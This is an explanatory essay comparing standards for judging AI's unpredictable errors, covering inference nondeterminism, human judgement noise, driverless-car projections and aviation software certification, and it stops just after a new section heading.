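# Should AI's unpredictable errors be judged by the standard applied to human operators?

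## What an unpredictable error is, and what AI is compared with

Artificial intelligence systems now write software, answer customers, read medical scans and drive cars. People used to do some of these jobs, and conventional machines did others. We expect different things of the two: an employer accepts some mistakes from a clerk but none from a pocket calculator. Neither expectation fits AI systems well, because many of them can give different answers to the same request, and even good ones sometimes fail where their users had no reason to expect it. An unpredictable error is one whose time and place the user cannot foresee.

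People disagree about how to judge such errors. Some would accept a system if it does at least as well as a specified kind of person doing the same job (the human standard). Others want it to be as dependable as the conventional machines that do comparable work (the machine standard). Still others want requirements based on how AI in particular fails (a separate standard).

A case from August 2025 illustrates the disagreement. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, a large language model, which is an AI system that is trained to predict text and answers by choosing one piece of text after another. The company was advertising the model's results on problems from a university mathematics tournament. Sherwood News reported that on 7 August a user named Kieran Healy posted an answer in which GPT-5 wrongly said that the word "blueberry" has three b's. According to the blogger minimaxir (2025), Healy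 objected several times and got the same answer, and other users reproduced the error, but not every time.

A week later, the technology essayist Miessler (2025) took up the blueberry error in *Stop Judging AI Using Standards You Don't Apply to Humans* and argued that people are no better. If one security expert assesses the same target ten times over a few months, Miessler wrote, the ten assessments will vary enormously. In September another blogger, Axbom (2025), called this kind of argument bizarre. People use a calculator because they want the right answer every time, Axbom argued, and it doesn't sometimes give wildly wrong answers with no sign of how far to trust them.

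So the human worker and the calculator are two of the things people compare AI with. A third is the autopilot.

- The calculator stands for answers that nobody checks. It does one narrow job, and Axbom is content with that: a calculator cannot write poems, but perhaps people can do without the poems.
- The autopilot acts in a changing world with lives at stake, and pilots still leave it to work by itself for long stretches. They can do so because regulators approve such equipment under strict rules. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite the US aviation regulator's demand that flight-critical software run deterministically.
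- The human worker makes mistakes, and organisations plan for them. Emberton advises readers to stop thinking of AI as software and to treat it, to a first approximation, as human. Then the old remedies become available, such as asking several workers and having them check one another. A commenter whom Willison (2025) quoted adds that process engineers have always had to design around human error rates, and that software engineers are unusual in having had deterministic parts for so long.

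### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a score for how well that token would continue the text so far. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

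where *T* is a setting called the temperature. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the draw as a weighted random choice that the temperature controls.

If a model is choosing among only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 they are about 87%, 12% and 2%. As the temperature approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 100%. The model computes each new token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already chosen, so a single unlikely choice can change the rest of the answer.

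At temperature 0 the program just takes the token with the highest score. There is no draw any more, so the same question should always produce the same text. In practice it often doesn't, and Anthropic warns developers of this in its documentation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traced the cause, which is a little surprising:

1. Computers store numbers with a limited count of digits and round off the rest, so the order of an addition matters. Add 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtract 10²⁰, and the computer returns 0. Do the subtraction first and it returns 0.1.
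2. A server processes the requests of many users together, in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
3. The routines that do the arithmetic split up long sums in different ways for different batch sizes. The order of addition changes, and the rounding changes with it.
4. The scores therefore shift very slightly. Where two tokens are almost tied, the winner can change, and from there the answers part.

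To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common came up only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

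Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The texts varied, but at this point none of them was wrong.

Whether the server is non-deterministic depends on what counts as its input. If all its users repeat their requests exactly, it returns the same texts. But a single user doesn't see or control the other users' requests, so for that user the same input gives different outputs.

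At temperature 0, numerical noise matters mainly when a model gives two options nearly equal probability. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, attributes the remaining variation to the few items where this happens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities and found that the noise has a large effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly any on those near 0 or 1. Random sampling is a much bigger source of variation. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), about 24% of repeated runs of GPT-4o mini, an older small model, gave distinct outputs at temperature 0, and almost every run did at 0.7.

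The wording of a model's answer also changes far more often than the final answer itself. Xin, Feng and colleagues (*Detent*, 2026) gave one model 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature 0 under three levels of server load. The text of the solution changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%.

Operators can now remove this variation at some loss of speed. Thinking Machines Lab's demonstration needed 42 seconds for work that normally took 26, and the system that Xin and colleagues built a year later adds 4% to 17% to the time per token. Not every "deterministic" mode is reliably deterministic, though. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the modes of two widely used serving programs, and both passed nearly every test on one model but failed in every category of test on another. Still, whether a language model gives exactly the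 same output for the same input is now largely an engineering choice, so arguments that assume AI is random by nature depend on a property that operators can mostly switch off.

### Deterministic, predictable, reliable, explainable

Removing the randomness would not have settled the argument between Miessler and Axbom. Qin and colleagues define deterministic operation formally and add that a system can satisfy the definition while producing the wrong output. A program that wrongly counts three b's every time is still deterministic. People in the debate often confuse determinism with three other properties.

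A reliable system seldom fails at its job. (Rabanser and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include consistency between runs and resistance to disturbances.) A system can be reliable without being deterministic. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same set of tasks, and the success rate was close to 96% each time, although the details varied. Making a system more deterministic can also make it less reliable. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) removed the randomness from three AI agents that operate a computer by themselves, and two became more reliable while the third became less reliable.

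Predictability depends on the user's knowledge as well as on the system. A casino cannot predict a single spin of the roulette wheel, but it can predict its yearly takings fairly accurately. Users of AI are often in a similar position, able to predict overall performance but not individual errors, and this is less useful to them than to a casino. Practitioners in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described an "8 out of 10 correct" problem, in which most outputs are right but nobody can tell which ones are wrong, so nobody can trust any of them without a check. A system could help by flagging outputs in which it has low confidence, a signal that Axbom finds lacking. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence matches their average success rate better than it used to. On one of the two sets of tasks, however, stated confidence had become no better at distinguishing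 successes from failures, which is what a user would need to know which answers to check.

A system is explainable if someone can give the real reason for a particular output. Rounding completely explains the Feynman experiment, but that explanation doesn't help anyone predict which text the next user will get. Language models can also produce reasons on request, but *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) cautions that a fluent chain of reasoning may be constructed after the fact, and that a correct answer can follow from an invalid argument.

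### What repeating the question reveals

Four simple systems illustrate the differences. Two are deterministic and two are random. In each pair, one is wrong about once in a hundred cases and the other is almost never wrong.

| | Wrong in 1% of cases | Almost never wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Fixed classifier: always wrong on the same 1% of cases | Adding program with a hidden bug |
| Random | Random classifier: wrong on any case 1% of the time | Randomised test for prime numbers |

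If the classifiers each sort 10,000 scans into "healthy" and "ill" and get about 100 wrong, they score about the same on an ordinary accuracy test.

If users run every scan a second time, the fixed classifier returns the same 10,000 verdicts, including the 100 wrong ones. Users gain no new information from the repeat, and the perfect agreement may even reassure them. The random classifier gives different verdicts on about 198 scans (2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 10,000), and almost all its errors are among these. It gets only about one scan wrong both times. With three runs and a majority vote, the expected number of errors falls from 100 to about 3, provided that errors are independent between runs.

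One advantage of the fixed classifier is that its errors stay the same, so people can list the ones they find. If the 100 scans have something in common, such as coming from the same old scanner, the hospital can send that scanner's images to a doctor from then on. No such list exists for the random classifier. But until someone makes the list, both classifiers' errors are equally unpredictable to the doctor who uses them. Statisticians would call the doctor's uncertainty about the fixed classifier epistemic (due to missing knowledge) and their uncertainty about the random one aleatory (due to chance). People without training seem to feel the difference too. Both kinds came up when *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) asked 20 online workers what it means to be able to predict an AI system.

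The prime-number test is random and extremely reliable. In each round it picks a number at random and uses it to look for proof that the candidate is not prime. A candidate that is not prime passes one round with a probability of at most 1/4, and 20 rounds with a probability of at most (1/4)²⁰, which is less than one in a trillion. Repetition makes the test reliable, and the idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. *Loss* (Campolo, 2025), a history of error as a statistical notion, describes John von Neumann's lectures of the late 1940s on how to get acceptable accuracy from parts that malfunction at random by sending each signal along many lines at once.

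Suppose the adding program adds figures in whatever order they arrive, and its programmer never thought about very large numbers. It passes every test on ordinary sums. Then someone enters 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰, and it returns 0 instead of 0.1. Repeating the calculation gives 0 again, so only a different input or an independent method of calculation will expose the bug. The user has no more warning of it than Healy had of the third b.

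Language models mix these types, because their chance of error differs from question to question. The experiment by Xin and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the mixture. At the lowest load, the model got 83 of the 1,319 problems wrong. Only 33 problems got different answers at different loads, so at least 50 of the 83 wrong answers were the same every time. With sampling off, most of this model's errors were therefore of the fixed kind, and asking again would not have exposed them.

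Turning off sampling can produce fixed errors. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 40% and a wrong one 60%, sampling will produce the right answer about four times in ten, and a user who asks repeatedly will at least notice that the answers vary. At temperature 0, the model gets the question wrong every time. *GYROval* (2026) reports a similar warning from the researcher Miller that a lower temperature may only move the variation from between runs to between questions, where repetition cannot average it out.

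The random part grows when sampling is left on or a task has many steps. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently, and the newest models were not reliably more consistent. The study's consistency score is the average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The fixed classifier scores the maximum of 1 and the random classifier about 0.96, although both are equally accurate. A system that failed every task every time would also score 1.

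### Three questions for a standard

"By what standard should we judge it?" can mean at least three things, and the four properties matter differently to each.

Whether to deploy a system depends mainly on how often it fails, how bad the failures are and what the alternative is. Whether it behaves exactly the same way each time matters less. A hospital choosing between a tired doctor and the random classifier has no obvious reason to care that the classifier is random.

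How to supervise an AI system depends on where its errors fall and how they can be detected. The random classifier should be run twice, with a person reviewing the cases where the two runs disagree. Running the fixed classifier twice would waste money, so the hospital needs varied tests and a different method as a cross-check. The amount of supervision also affects whether to deploy a system. In Rabanser and colleagues' example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

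Who is to blame depends on who could have foreseen or prevented the failure. A developer who tested the fixed classifier properly could have found the problem with the old scanner. Nobody could have predicted which scan the random classifier would get wrong next, but its developer and the hospital could both have known that it would get about one in a hundred wrong.

Someone can therefore accept an AI system because it errs less often than the staff it replaces, and still refuse to supervise it the way they supervise staff. Miessler's comparison is a good reply to people who dismiss a system merely because its answers vary, since they would have to dismiss the security expert as well. It is a much weaker reply to Axbom, who wants to know when an answer is safe to use unchecked. Clients can't know that about the expert's answers either, which is why careful ones ask for a second opinion.

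## The case for the human standard

Miessler's point about the security expert is part of a larger argument. People already do most of the jobs that AI systems are taking on, and they get some of the work wrong. If an AI system gets less of it wrong, rejecting the system because its mistakes are strange or hard to foresee leaves the work to people who do it worse.

Miessler argues that complaints about AI also apply to people. Like AI, people may make things up as they go along. They seldom know how a sentence will end when they start it, and someone who lists eleven favourite restaurants on Monday may list different ones on Wednesday. Miessler also argues that anyone who calls AI output trash should say the same of plenty of telephone customer service.

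In *If you think AIs hallucinate, have you met humans?*, Emberton describes AI's false answers as a side effect of a compressed, fuzzy kind of memory, which also lets a model handle ordinary language in a way that software cannot. People who think of AI as software see such answers as bugs. Human memory is fuzzy too; nobody, for example, can list everywhere they learned that racism is bad. Emberton concedes that the likeness is only approximate. In *Humans versus Machines*, Marcus objects that a different underlying process produces AI's errors, but the human standard only requires the results to be comparable.

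The argument has four premises:

1. What matters in deciding whether to use a system is the result: how often it fails and how much harm the failures do.
2. The realistic alternative is a person, who also fails.
3. At this job, the system fails no more often and no more harmfully than that person.
4. Refusing it therefore gains nothing, and where the system is better or cheaper, refusal costs lives, money or work that never gets done.

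So people should accept the system, even though they can't foresee its errors.

The first premise is a value judgement. The third is empirical, and its supporters must establish it separately for each job. The second is partly empirical, because the alternative to the AI may be another machine or nobody at all. Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, tested models as markers of medical students' case summaries. Most training software for this exercise gives little individual feedback, so for many students the alternative to an imperfect AI marker is no marker.

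Nearly everything Miessler and Emberton offer supports the second premise. Supporters often have only a hunch about the third. In *Can't help hallucinating*, Wee quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who suspects that models "probably hallucinate less than humans" but adds that it depends on how you measure it.

### How much people vary

Researchers have measured human inconsistency for decades. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised the subject in their 2021 book *Noise*. Their word "noise" means unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. Bias, by contrast, pushes judgements in one direction. For numerical judgements the two add up in a simple way:

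average squared error = bias² + noise²,

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. If adjusters value a $1,000 insurance claim at $1,100 on average, with a standard deviation of $200, the average squared error is 100² + 200² = 50,000, and noise accounts for four fifths of it. An overpayment to one customer doesn't make up for an underpayment to another.

Real insurers can be less consistent than that. Becker's Hospital Review's *The ironically quiet threat plaguing organizations* describes an audit in which an insurance company had its staff assess identical cases. Underwriters' prices differed by a median of 55%, and claims adjusters' payouts by a median of 43%.

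Miessler also says that experts disagree with themselves, and radiologists do. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) reports a 2010 experiment at Massachusetts General Hospital in which three experienced radiologists blindly re-read 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans. They had major disagreements with a colleague's earlier report in 26% of cases and with their own in 32%. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists read the same 65 lung scans twice, and each radiologist's two readings differed on 11 to 21 of the scans.

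Both sets of figures are far above the 3–5% everyday error rate that Brady gives for radiologists. Disagreement isn't always error, and researchers presumably choose harder scans than average.

Fingerprint examiners are more consistent. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints each that they had compared about seven months earlier, without telling them they had seen the pairs before. The examiners repeated 89% of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger and 90% of their decisions that they didn't. Most of the decisions they changed became "inconclusive".

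A high rate of agreement can also hide a lot of disagreement. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, analysed breast scans that two readers in the English screening programme had judged independently. The readers agreed on 93.6% of the 86,287 women at their first screening, mostly because so many scans were plainly normal. At least one reader wanted to recall 10,721 women for more tests, but both wanted to recall only 5,179 of those, or 48%.

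The evidence on judges is weaker. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), most judges decided pairs of their own similar cases the same way 60–80% of the time, but similar cases can differ in ways that matter. A study cited in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that parole boards grant fewer requests as a session goes on and more again after a meal. Critics replied that the cases did not come up in random order.

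Miessler complains that people are extremely non-deterministic "and nobody seems to notice". Human noise is hard to notice because, as Kahneman told The Conversation, it cannot be identified in a single judgement, only in a set of them. A user can make a chatbot answer again in seconds, whereas Ulery and colleagues had to wait seven months for their examiners to forget their earlier decisions. When people do notice human noise, they don't always forgive it. An article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, also titled *Noise*, describes a customer who accidentally sent the same application to two offices of a financial firm and went to a competitor because the two quotes were so different. Research on noise is a good argument for replacing unreliable people with something better, but it doesn't show that anyone should be satisfied with human reliability.

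### People and models on the same task

A fair comparison of consistency sets one person's repeated answers against one model's, or several people's answers against several models'. Researchers often compare one kind of consistency with the other instead. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts and language models rated transcripts of counselling sessions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.20 for agreement with one another, while three of the models scored between 0.85 and 0.94 for agreement with their own repeated ratings. In *Assessing diagnostic performance of multimodal AI and human experts*, the models read X-rays of the mouth and jaw twice but the radiologists read them only once, so nobody could calculate how consistent each radiologist was.

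Fairer comparisons have sometimes found more disagreement among people and sometimes more among models. On the legal questions in *Generative Gap Filling*, people disagreed with one another much more than the models did. In *Evaluation of large language models for PI-RADS score extraction*, Wen, Qian and colleagues (2026) had people and models assign cancer-risk scores from written reports of prostate scans. The two radiologists who agreed best scored 0.68 for agreement, while the two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.52.

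People's answers vary much less when they transcribe than when they judge. In *Who labels best?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists only had to copy findings from written reports into fixed fields, and their agreement with one another was 0.985.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) comes closest to testing Miessler's claim directly. The researchers gave everyday reasoning problems to language models and to people, and tested the people twice. People's accuracy the first time correlated only moderately with their accuracy the second time (0.60). In 15 of 22 combinations of problem type and format, one small model's answers matched individual participants' answers as closely as the participants' own two sets of answers matched each other. This supports Emberton's "first approximation", at least for puzzles of this kind, but it doesn't show that the model was right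 more often.

Recent models are fairly consistent when asked the same medical question twice. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 94% of ChatGPT-5.5's 150 pairs of answers about respiratory problems agreed clinically, as did 89% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 85% of Grok 4.1's. Outright contradictions occurred in one, three and five pairs respectively. The agreement rates are close to the fingerprint examiners' 90%, although the tasks are very different.

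AI also resembles human operators in that its consistency varies widely from case to case. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models repeatedly compared pairs of answers and changed their verdict in about 14% of repeats. Each model gave the same verdict every time on about a third of the 29 questions, but on a few its verdicts split almost evenly. Ulery and colleagues found the same pattern in fingerprint examiners, who almost always repeated their decisions on some pairs of prints and rarely did on others. For both, an average rate of inconsistency is a poor guide to any particular case.

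A model can be consistent without being accurate. The three large models that Stadler and colleagues tested gave nearly the same marks on all five runs, but even the best matched the experts' marks only 77% of the time.

### The cost of waiting

The best-known numbers for the fourth premise come from 2017, when Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, modelled the introduction of driverless cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their scenarios for the United States:

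| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| On sale from | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect (about 90% better) | By 2035 | From the start |
| Driverless cars cover 80% of miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths in this comparison. A simplified calculation shows where the difference comes from. The number of lives driverless cars save in a year is roughly the number of road deaths there would be without them, times the share of miles they cover, times how much safer they are. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If driverless cars covered 5% of the miles and were 10% safer, they would save about 185 lives a year. If they covered 80% of the miles and were 90% safer, they would save more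 than 26,000.

The slightly safer cars of the first years save hardly anyone. The early scenario saves more lives because drivers take decades to replace their cars, and in that scenario they start 20 years sooner. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that a strict rule would keep the cars off the market until 2040, even though they are nearly perfect by 2035 in the early scenario. Kalra and Groves expected strict rules to slow progress because the cars improve with miles driven on the road, and small test fleets cover few miles. But if developers could make the cars nearly perfect sooner through testing and simulation, fewer lives would be lost by waiting.

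Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and waiting didn't save lives in the long run in any of them. RAND's *Enemy of Good*, an interactive version of the model, warns that the forces involved are "deeply uncertain". Kalra didn't recommend introducing autonomous cars as soon as they beat the average driver, because a bad crash could set off a backlash that stopped the whole industry. Kalra thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of a company developing autonomous vehicles, and said this had not influenced the report.

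The model is now mostly of historical interest. No such car went on sale to consumers in 2020, and driverless cars arrived as company-run taxis instead. Waymo's crash record is better evidence of their safety than any projection from 2017.

Kalra also asked whether to let the cars onto the road when they are like teenage drivers, or to wait until they are as good as professionals. We let teenagers drive, although they are worse than average, because they can't become good drivers any other way. The same reasoning would justify a system that is still slightly worse than people, as long as it improves through use. This goes further than the human standard as Miessler and Emberton present it, and other road users would bear the risk.

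The harm from waiting is easier to calculate for an office choosing a language model. Suppose the staff get 4% of cases wrong and the model 3%. If the office handles 100,000 cases a year, each year of delay means 1,000 extra errors. But if the model's true rate is 5%, adopting it means 1,000 extra errors a year. The argument therefore depends on how accurate the measurement behind the third premise is.

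### Doubt, and the missing comparison

Critics reply that a person can slow down over a hard case or admit to being unsure. The fingerprint examiners, for example, were noticeably less likely to reach the same decision again on comparisons they had rated "difficult", so a laboratory could use their ratings to choose which decisions to recheck.

Suppose a nurse and a model each get 10 of 100 cases wrong, and each flags 20 as doubtful for a doctor to check. The nurse's 20 include 8 of the 10 errors. The model's flags are no better than chance, so its 20 include only 2. If the doctor corrects every error in the flagged cases, 2 of the nurse's errors remain and 8 of the model's, although both started with the same error rate.

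Supporters of the human standard can fairly answer that people often have no doubt to admit when they make a mistake. According to Brady, 60–80% of radiologists' errors are failures of perception, in which the radiologist never noticed the abnormality, so asking "are you sure?" wouldn't have helped much. Users can also tell many current models to spend longer on a problem. How well a model's stated confidence predicts its errors needs to be measured, as it does for people. Rabanser and colleagues' mixed results suggest that nobody should assume it predicts them well.

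A harder objection to answer is that "people err too" doesn't compare how often people and AI err. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared nurses with two models, both now old, at sorting about 1,500 patients by urgency, and treated a physician's decision as correct. The nurses matched the physician 53% of the time, ChatGPT 4o 76% and Grok 3 47%. The nurses' error rate was the same in both comparisons, so the fact that they erred couldn't show which model did better than they did.

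Some of Miessler's and Emberton's examples, such as a list of favourite restaurants or Emberton's question about which colour of food to eat for life, have no right answer, so a changed reply isn't an error. But saying that "blueberry" has three b's is always wrong, and most adults who can spell the word would count the b's correctly.

### What its supporters have to measure

Anyone who relies on the human standard therefore owes some measurements, and they are more demanding than the slogan suggests.

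- They have to say which person they mean. Lawfare reports a blinded study in which contract law professors rated 3.5% of AI answers harmful, but nearly 40% of one fellow professor's. Almost any system would look good beside that professor. British law names its person for driving, the careful and competent driver.
- The person should have their usual safeguards, and so should the system. English breast screening uses two readers and settles their disagreements by arbitration, so a system that would replace the whole arrangement has to beat the arrangement, and beating one tired reader isn't enough.
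- Both sides need the same cases, in the mixture that real work brings. If most cases are easy, the hard ones need a separate count, or they will disappear into the average as they did in the breast-screening figures.
- Someone has to decide what counts as an error. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner explained that a sympathetic defendant swayed the judges slightly and the AI not at all. Whether that makes the AI the better judge depends on whether sympathy has a place in judging.
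- The answer key needs checking too, because people usually write it. Mayank Kejriwal, a computer scientist, describes in Discover how several people independently answered the common-sense questions in tests for AI. They disagreed enough that noise could account for 4–10% of a system's performance, which is more than the gap between many rival systems.

Comparisons between AI and people also need many cases. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*, GPT-5.2 and two experienced nurses assessed the same 50 cases, and GPT-5.2 agreed slightly better with the reference answers (0.90, against 0.83 and 0.84). With so few cases, that difference could easily be luck. If radiologists get 4% of scans wrong and a system gets 3% wrong, researchers need about 5,300 scans for each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5%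 significance level. They need fewer if both read the same scans and tend to get the same ones wrong. Most of the experiments that tested people twice used fewer than a hundred cases.

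## The case for the machine standard

Supporters of the machine standard would have little interest in these measurements, because they think a machine that errs about as often as a person is hardly worth having. People made calculators, clocks and databases because human arithmetic, timekeeping and memory are unreliable, and an equally unreliable replacement doesn't solve that problem.

Axbom illustrates the machine standard with a calculator, which has to be right "ALL THE TIME". Suppose a bookkeeper has 200 sums to do, and each takes a minute by hand or five seconds on a calculator. A perfect calculator reduces the work from 200 minutes to about 17. Suppose instead that the calculator gets two of the sums wrong, gives the same wrong answers when they are re-entered, and doesn't show which two they are. A bookkeeper who needs every answer to be right must then do all 200 by hand, so a 1%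 error rate eliminates the time saving, though not for a bookkeeper who can accept two wrong answers.

Other work also rests on the assumption that the machine is right. A spreadsheet feeds a tax return, the tax return supports a loan application, and nobody redoes the sums. In 1994, Intel learned how seriously people take this assumption, when a mathematician discovered that its Pentium processor got certain divisions wrong. The fault affected about one in nine billion divisions of random numbers. Intel argued at first that ordinary users would never notice, then gave in to public anger and offered everyone a new chip, at a cost of $475 million.

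### How small errors stack up

If a job has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the job, then the whole job succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To succeed as often, a job ten times as long needs steps that fail a tenth as often. The everyday radiologist Brady describes is wrong about 4% of the time and still does valuable work, but a chain of 100 steps with that error rate would succeed less than 2% of the time. Computers need far more reliable parts, because a processor that performs three billion operations a second and gets one in a billion wrong would make three errors every second.

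The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If a check catches nine errors in ten and the system then redoes those steps correctly, the success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the chance that all 100 steps succeed rises from 37% to 90%. Human organisations complete long jobs in much the same way. Errors can also cluster in a few jobs. A system that fails at every step of one job in a hundred, and at no step of the others, has a 99% success rate per step and still completes 99% of its jobs.

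The 37% figure applies to long chains of unrelated steps that nobody checks, and is not a forecast for any particular AI system. But people like to give such chains to machines, since checking takes up the time that the machine was supposed to save.

### One in a billion

Aviation applies the machine standard more strictly than almost any other industry. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, demands that regulators certify AI "to the same standards as any other system in civil aviation". The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, broadly agrees. In September, it told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that AI "cannot lower safety expectations" (EASA, 2026).

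Engineers first list the ways an aircraft's systems could fail, then classify each failure by its worst effect. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be, and the more rigorously developers must work on any software involved.

| Worst effect of the failure | Highest acceptable frequency, per flight hour | Development level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely | about 1 in a billion | A |
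| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major: much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor: a nuisance | about 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No effect on safety | no limit | E |

Regulators call the frequency in the top row "extremely improbable". Sassofia (2024), a training firm, explains that under the European definition, nobody expects such a failure during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. Under the American guidance, *AC 25.1309-1*, designers must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

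The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation that regulators made decades ago. They wanted new designs to do no worse than the existing fleet, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally among them, which allowed each type of failure once per billion hours. So they based even this standard on the accident record of aircraft that people flew.

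### Why nobody measures it

For hardware, engineers can often calculate such a tiny probability from larger ones. If each of two pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This doesn't work for two copies of a program, because both contain the same bugs and fail on the same inputs.

The alternative is to test the software for long enough, and a short derivation shows how long that is. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below *p*, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system failing at rate *p* would manage it only 5% of the time:

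(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A chatbot that answers 300 questions without an error may still get up to 1% of all such questions wrong, by what statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence, by testing alone, that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years, or 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. For 99% confidence they would need 4.6 billion hours. A single failure would raise the requirement for 95% confidence to about 4.7 billion hours, and any change to the software would put the earlier hours in doubt. The same arithmetic determines how many miles of driving it takes to show that a driverless car is safe.

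Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that nobody can measure the reliability of life-critical software statistically. Neither extrapolating from the rate at which programmers find and fix bugs nor building the system from several separately written programs solves this problem.

Regulators therefore judge flight software by how its developers made it. Under the main standard, DO-178, developers list what the software must do, link each part of the code to a requirement, test every requirement and record how much of the code the tests exercised. AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?* describes an earlier edition, in which the amount of evidence required depends on how much harm a fault could do. The controls that turn a pilot's movements into electrical signals are at level A, which requires the most evidence.

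This evidence is indirect. The one-in-a-billion calculation leaves out software faults, and nobody has shown that level A software meets that rate. Flight software has no measured failure rate, so asking AI to match its reliability means asking it to match a record of careful work and few accidents.

Not all critical machines have to be that reliable. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* contrasts flight control with the software that protects Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. That software was allowed to fail once in every 1,000 times it was needed. Reactor protection acts only when something else has already gone wrong, so it can fail more often per use and still rarely cause harm. By the rule of three, 3,000 realistic tests without a failure would support the claim that the software meets this limit, and engineers can run that many.

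### What an autopilot does at its limits

An autopilot holds a course, altitude or speed under conditions its designers have specified. When its sensors disagree too much or the aircraft leaves those conditions, it typically disconnects and sounds an alarm, and the pilots take over. The alarm marks the moment when people should stop relying on the machine, and Axbom finds that sort of signal lacking in AI.

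Disconnecting is safe only if somebody can take over, and people who supervise automation have lapses of attention. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France flight over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended, but the crew mishandled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

Language models don't reliably disconnect when they reach their limits. The European Cockpit Association warned in the Halldale article that AI systems outside their intended conditions may stop answering, or may offer "made-up solutions" without alerting the user. Pilots can train for an autopilot that stops responding, but a confident false answer gives them no reason to take over.

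### Why learned systems fit badly

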